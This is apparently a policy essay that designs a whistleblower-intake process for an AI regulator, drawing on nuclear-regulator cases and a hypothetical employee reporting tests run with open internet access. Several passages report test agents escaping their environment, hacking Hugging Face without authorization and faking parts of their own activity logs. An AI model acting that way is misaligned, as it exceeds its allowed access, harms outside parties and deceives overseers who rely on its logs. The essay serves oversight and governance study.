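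The intake officer enters the report in a central log the same day and finds a related entry. Two months earlier, one of the company's lobbyists had told another official that test teams sometimes need internet access. The official didn't think it was important but logged it, because staff must record any sign that a company's practice differs from its framework. In 1993 the NRC's project manager for Millstone 1 learned that the full-core offloads were a problem and did not tell his superiors. A central log lets everyone handling a case see what one official has heard, even if that official didn't consider it an allegation.

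The log would also collect many trivial reports. Beri and Baker note that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in 2024, at least 500 for each of the 30 to 50 people who sift them, and that critics consider this team far too small. An AI regulator would hear from fewer insiders because it would oversee fewer companies, but it would need a separate queue for complaints from the public.

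A more serious objection is that company staff may stop speaking freely if officials write down what they say. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay in favor of supervising AI developers much as regulators supervise banks, says informal contact is valuable because it can reveal problems before they appear in official reports. The agency could log only the discrepancy, but staff would still be somewhat less candid. That loss is worth accepting because at Millstone, one official learned of the problem through informal contact, but this did not help the rest of the agency.

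### Urgent screening

Two duty officers, at least one of them an engineer, decide by the next day whether the danger can wait for a review board. They answer the same written questions in every case: when the next test is, whether the model could reach systems outside the company, whether anyone would notice, and whether they could undo the harm.

At Peach Bottom, the NRC twice found no immediate safety issue in a letter about sleeping guards, then took a similar concern much more seriously after a television reporter called. Asking the same questions about every allegation would help an AI regulator's officials judge the hazard itself, whether or not a reporter is about to broadcast it.

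The NRC normally allows 30 days before a board first meets, which is too slow for AI testing. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mission Local, OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and the agents gained unauthorized internet access between June and July. Nadia tells the duty officers through the website that her team will start testing a stronger model in 12 days. They decide the case is not an emergency but must go to a board within the week.

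Some reports would need an even faster response. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which proposes safeguards for a government-led AI project, recommends emergency channels modeled on a US system for passing on critical intelligence. It also recommends a protected channel for technical staff with safety concerns. A regulator's main expense would be keeping engineers on call who can tell a dangerous test from a routine one, since AI companies can outbid the government for them.

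Companies would object that an unverified anonymous message could stop an expensive test. The agency could limit the damage by capping any pause a duty officer orders at three days unless a senior official extends it. Some false alarms would still cost companies money. A pause would also lead the company to suspect that somebody had reported it, so duty officers should not order one merely to be cautious.

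### A dated decision by a board

The board meets on day 4. Its members are a senior official, an engineer, a lawyer and someone from an office that does not oversee Nadia's company. They record the date, their decision and their reasons.

In 1994 NRC inspectors classified the mismatch at Millstone 1 as minor while reviewing a batch of event reports. A board would have ruled on the problem separately, and a later reader could have questioned that ruling.

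But a board can follow its procedure and still reach the wrong answer, as the NRC did on the Peach Bottom letter after holding two board meetings and closing the case within its target time. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from other hazardous industries, warns against "superficial adherence to predetermined safety procedures." Nadia's board therefore has to write down which fact matters most and who will check it without relying on the company's word. In her case, that fact is whether the connection was open during the tests.

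Boards also take up senior officials' time. An AI regulator could probably manage with fewer boards than the NRC, but only if intake staff settle duplicate and plainly irrelevant reports themselves.

### Technical review

Only six people work on Nadia's team, so a demand for only that team's records would point to her. The board instead demands records of hacking tests from every large developer and orders all of them to preserve their data. Developers that nobody has accused could reasonably complain about the extra work, so the agency should do this only when a narrower demand would expose its source.

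GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends specifying in advance which data AI developers must keep. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, so reviewers should look first for records from firewalls and other systems that the model could not alter.

At Millstone, NRC reviewers never asked for the dates of past refuelings. The AI regulator asks the equivalent question and learns that the connection was open in 31 of the team's 40 tests. Nobody had assessed the risk in writing before opening it.

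Nadia's managers reply that none of the 31 tests led to an escape. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If every test has the same chance p of an escape, the probability of seeing none in 31 tests is

(1 − p)^31

This probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 9%, so a clean record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an average of one escape every 11 tests. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have noticed an escape, although people often read the logs late, and that the next, more capable model will behave like the earlier ones. Managers at Millstone made a similar argument from experience about the fuel pool.

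Reviewers also need to know how serious an escape could be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists questions the public could not answer about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard it was to get out of the test environment, whether the prompts pushed the model toward such behavior, how soon the company noticed, and whether similar incidents had happened before. Most of these questions would be just as useful to ask before anything has gone wrong.

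The agency must also decide for itself what to examine. Mission Local reported that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had to limit their work to 18 days of activity. They also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been. A volunteer may have to accept such terms to get any access, but a regulator with legal powers should not.

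In this review, the agency can establish whether the company followed what it had published and, if not, whether anyone assessed the departure beforehand. It can conclude less about the size of the danger. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that AI has no agreed measure comparable to the estimated frequency of core damage at a reactor.

### Asking the company

On day 9 the agency has the records and considers writing to the company. At Peach Bottom, the NRC asked Exelon to investigate an allegation against Exelon's own managers. An AI regulator could set four conditions for such a request:

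- The agency already has any records that the company might alter.
- The people who will investigate do not report to the managers involved.
- The agency can describe the problem in useful detail without exposing its source.
- Staff have asked the source, if they can reach the person, what the company is likely to say and how to check it.

The NRC left useful details out of its letter to Exelon, probably to protect its source. The order of events in Nadia's case lets the agency cite the dates and network settings of all 31 tests without revealing her as the source, because it could have found them in the records on its own. It writes to the safety committee of the company's board and asks the company to close the connection before the next test.

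These conditions delay the agency by several days, during which the company might have fixed the problem itself. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, suggests that an evaluator normally take a serious concern first to a senior company employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body, and to the government only in exceptional cases.

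This order makes sense for a finding the company has not yet heard about, but Nadia has already complained twice. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem internally, and at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. By the time a regulator hears from an employee, the company has often had a chance to fix the problem. POGO, the watchdog group that criticized the NRC over Peach Bottom, would go further and refer as few allegations as possible to the company. That would be excessive when the company can correct an error in a day and nobody has accused its managers.

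On day 25 the company's chief safety officer sends the agency a four-day-old assessment that finds the connection harmless. The company has also revised its published framework to allow "controlled" internet access, which California's law would permit. The agency judges the 31 tests against the framework in force when they took place. It treats the new assessment as a claim to check, since nobody could have relied on it during those tests.

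### Retaliation as a separate case

On day 34 the company fires Nadia for sharing confidential information. The agency opens a second case with different investigators, and she gives them her name because they cannot investigate without it.

The NRC used to wait for the Department of Labor's final decision before penalizing a company for retaliation, and the time limit for a fine sometimes expired first. Its current directive separates retaliation complaints from safety concerns more clearly. If the Department of Labor tells the NRC about a retaliation complaint from someone who has never contacted the agency, NRC staff must obtain the complaint and enter the safety concern behind it as an allegation. An AI regulator should do the same with lawsuits and complaints to other agencies, because a hazard might otherwise appear only in an employment file.

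OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the fall of 2026 shows how hard it can be to decide whether a firing was retaliation. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the researchers dispute this. One had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organizations. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. An agency might need a year to decide who was right, but it could meanwhile examine any safety concerns the researchers had raised.

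Two sets of investigators will interview some of the same people, which costs money and tires witnesses. Separating the investigations could also keep each team from seeing useful evidence. A manager who punished the person who reported an open connection may have known it was dangerous, and an employee who invented the technical problem would be a less credible witness about the firing. The teams should share their findings, but neither should have to wait for the other. If Nadia settles with the company, the agency continues to investigate the tests.

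Reinstatement and back pay may not be enough to protect an AI worker. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. A temporary order protecting Nadia should therefore cover her stock as well as her salary. Her employer would object to paying somebody it accuses of leaking secrets, and the accusation might be true. The agency could reduce the risk of further leaks by barring her from the company's systems while it decides her case.

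Beri and Baker also propose paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any penalty, as the SEC does, or a larger share. Rewards might attract reports that the nuclear system never received, but they work only if penalties are large. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for breaking a safety framework would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000 per violation, far less than Kokotajlo had at stake.

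Protecting whistleblowers matters because retaliation is common in the cases we know about. Between 57 and 67 percent of those in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it. The sample has only 30 cases, drawn from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the rate among ordinary employees may be quite different. At least 40 percent of the sample doubted that anyone would act on their report. A prompt and specific reply might reduce that doubt, which legal protection does not address.

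### Escalation and old cases

A case should go to more senior officials when the company refuses to act or the case has been open too long. Nadia's company refuses to close the connection, so on day 12 the head of the agency orders it not to test the new model until it does. The company closes the connection two days later and runs the test.

The agency then has to find out whether managers deliberately misled the public about the safeguards. The NRC missed the deadline for fining Northeast over the early offloads, and its boards still do not have to review an old case when the only open question is with the investigators. The AI regulator should require reviews of those cases too, and should show the last date for imposing a penalty at the top of each file.

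| Step | NRC | AI regulator in Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Report reaches the coordinator or central log | 5 days | Same day |
| First board meeting | Normally 30 days | 4 days |
| First review of an old case | 6 months | 30 days |
| Later reviews | About every 4 months | Every 30 days, and before the company tests or uses a more capable model |
| Cases with only an investigation open | Exempt | Included |

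A new model from the company also triggers a review, because it could make a minor weakness dangerous before the next scheduled review. Companies would have to tell the agency when they start using models internally.

Frequent reviews take staff away from investigating and encourage officials to close cases early to avoid the next review. At Peach Bottom, a mistaken closure counted toward the NRC's timeliness goal. An AI regulator should count reopened cases as well as closed ones, and have an official from another office check a sample of closures.

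### Closure, complaints about the agency and published totals

The agency closes the safety case on day 85. It tells Nadia that it substantiated the open connection and the late log reviews, explains how it checked them and says that the company's assessment did not justify the practice. An investigation into whether managers deliberately misled anyone continues. GovAI recommends making developers plan how they will fix failures and then checking that they do, so the agency also schedules an inspection of the logs from the next three tests. It has to check because companies don't always do what they promise, as when Northeast failed to keep its promises to correct its safety documents.

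If Nadia thinks the agency got something wrong, she can take her objection to an office that did not handle her case. The NRC sends such objections back to the office that closed the allegation. A second office would take longer and know less about the case, but it would have less reason to defend the first answer.

Someone who reports a safety concern also needs somewhere to complain about the agency itself. At Millstone, the NRC's Inspector General found what the staff had overlooked. The NRC's *Reporting Suspected Wrongdoing and Processing OIG Referrals* (2022) gives the Inspector General's office authority to investigate whether the agency adequately oversees events that may affect public health and safety. An AI regulator's inspector general should have the same authority and be able to read the central log.

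Staff who expect a second investigation may become defensive and spend more time on paperwork. The outside body also cannot fix problems itself, and the two investigations may disagree, as they did over Peach Bottom. But the Inspector General had a reason to investigate what NRC staff had missed at Millstone, while the staff had no obvious reason to investigate it themselves.

An outside body would matter even more if the regulator were private. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator under the SEC, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities firms. Lawfare explains that FINRA is a private industry body under public supervision. Such a regulator might hire experts more easily, but employees would have reason to wonder whether a body formed by their industry would act against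 one of its largest members. A public inspector general should be able to examine how the regulator handles reports.

Last, the AI regulator should publish how many reports it received (including those nobody has reviewed), how long they have been open, and how many it substantiated. In the early 1990s, the NRC's database was not designed to alert anyone to a number of allegations as high as Millstone's. The NRC's directive now requires an annual report on allegations, according to the agency's *Allegation Program 2024 Annual Trends Report*.

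Publishing the number of reports about each company is riskier in AI than in nuclear power. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts only three to six US companies at the frontier. If the agency discloses that it received a single report about one of them last quarter, managers there may work out who made it. The agency could combine small numbers across companies and publish a company's own total only once it reaches, say, five in a year. Companies will also complain that a high number makes them look dangerous when it may only mean that their employees feel free to speak. They will sometimes be right, so officials should ask questions when the number rises suddenly but draw no conclusion from the number alone.

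### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Researchers disagree about how much nuclear history can teach AI regulators. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on that history. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to detect and monitor than nuclear material, that private companies dominate AI development, and that people disagree about the risks. They aim many of these objections at proposals for international control modeled on nuclear weapons agreements. Hatz found the works on domestic safety rules fairly optimistic, and several call for a single outside oversight body.

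*Catastrophic Liability* also sets the arms race aside and considers civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* finds banking more instructive than nuclear power, because bank supervisors can do nearly all their work remotely, from data and meetings, and because banks have a history of gaming the rules. The essay adds that nuclear power may be somewhat overregulated because its accidents are so dramatic. RAND studied seven US security compliance regimes, including the one for nuclear power, and warned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep out small firms.

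The skeptics have a stronger case against copying the NRC's licensing system than against copying its intake process. At Millstone and Peach Bottom, officials did not share what they knew, trusted the company's account and did not call the person who knew most. Officials at any agency could make these mistakes. An intake process also burdens companies much less than licensing, because most face extra work only when somebody reports a problem. The central log, the dated decision, the conditions for asking a company about an allegation, the separate retaliation case and the outside body should therefore work for AI with fairly small changes.

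The agency would have more trouble deciding what counts as a violation. A reactor has a license and a safety analysis report, and the company needs NRC approval for some departures from them. An AI company writes its own framework and can usually change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) pointed out that a company might not break any existing law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. California has since changed this for large developers, but a company can still protect itself by promising very little. If the agency finds that a company kept a vague promise, Nadia learns almost nothing about whether the tests are safe. Requiring a written assessment before any change that weakens a safeguard would help by giving reviewers a document to check.

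The agency would also have fewer ways to look into a report discreetly. An NRC inspector can examine a pump during a routine visit without telling the company that anyone complained. AI companies have no resident inspectors, so any unusual request may alert them. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that supervisors probably wouldn't need a permanent desk in the building if they had wide access to records and a team assigned to each company. The team could then check Nadia's report as part of its ordinary work. The essay acknowledges that such a team could come to identify with the company. The team would also still depend on the company to organize much of the information.

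An AI regulator may also have less time to investigate. From 1974 until at least 1991, operators at Millstone 1 moved fuel too early, so investigators could study the same reactor and the same practice years later. An AI company may replace a model within months. By the time an agency working at the NRC's pace reached a conclusion, the model might be out of use and the people who tested it might work elsewhere. The agency would have to keep copies of the model and its test environment, which would be expensive and would create another place from which they could be stolen.

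The hardest case is a danger that breaks no rule. If Nadia's company had never promised to keep its tests off the internet, the hazard would be the same, but she would have no violation to report. Similarly, a California official said at a hearing in August 2026 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory incident report under state law, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena explain how a serious incident can fall outside California's reporting law. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident that companies must report, and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials may need to investigate to find out whether an incident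 meets these conditions, but without a report they may never start. OpenAI later asked California to cover conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The NRC avoids part of this problem by accepting allegations of "inadequacy" as well as broken rules, and an AI regulator could do the same. Sayidali and colleagues want the law to protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that federal whistleblower law has used for decades. That standard would protect Nadia from retaliation, but the agency still could not act on the tests without the power to address a danger that breaks no rule. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports are of little use to an agency with limited authority. They recommend giving officials investigative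 powers and letting them update reporting rules as they learn more.

A power to stop a test that breaks no rule would be easy to abuse. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. A regulator could act more fairly by limiting such an order to a few weeks, publishing its reasons as far as security allows and letting the company appeal to a court. If the danger was likely to recur, the regulator would then have to propose a rule. Without such a power, it could investigate Nadia's report and confirm that the tests were dangerous, but it could not stop them.
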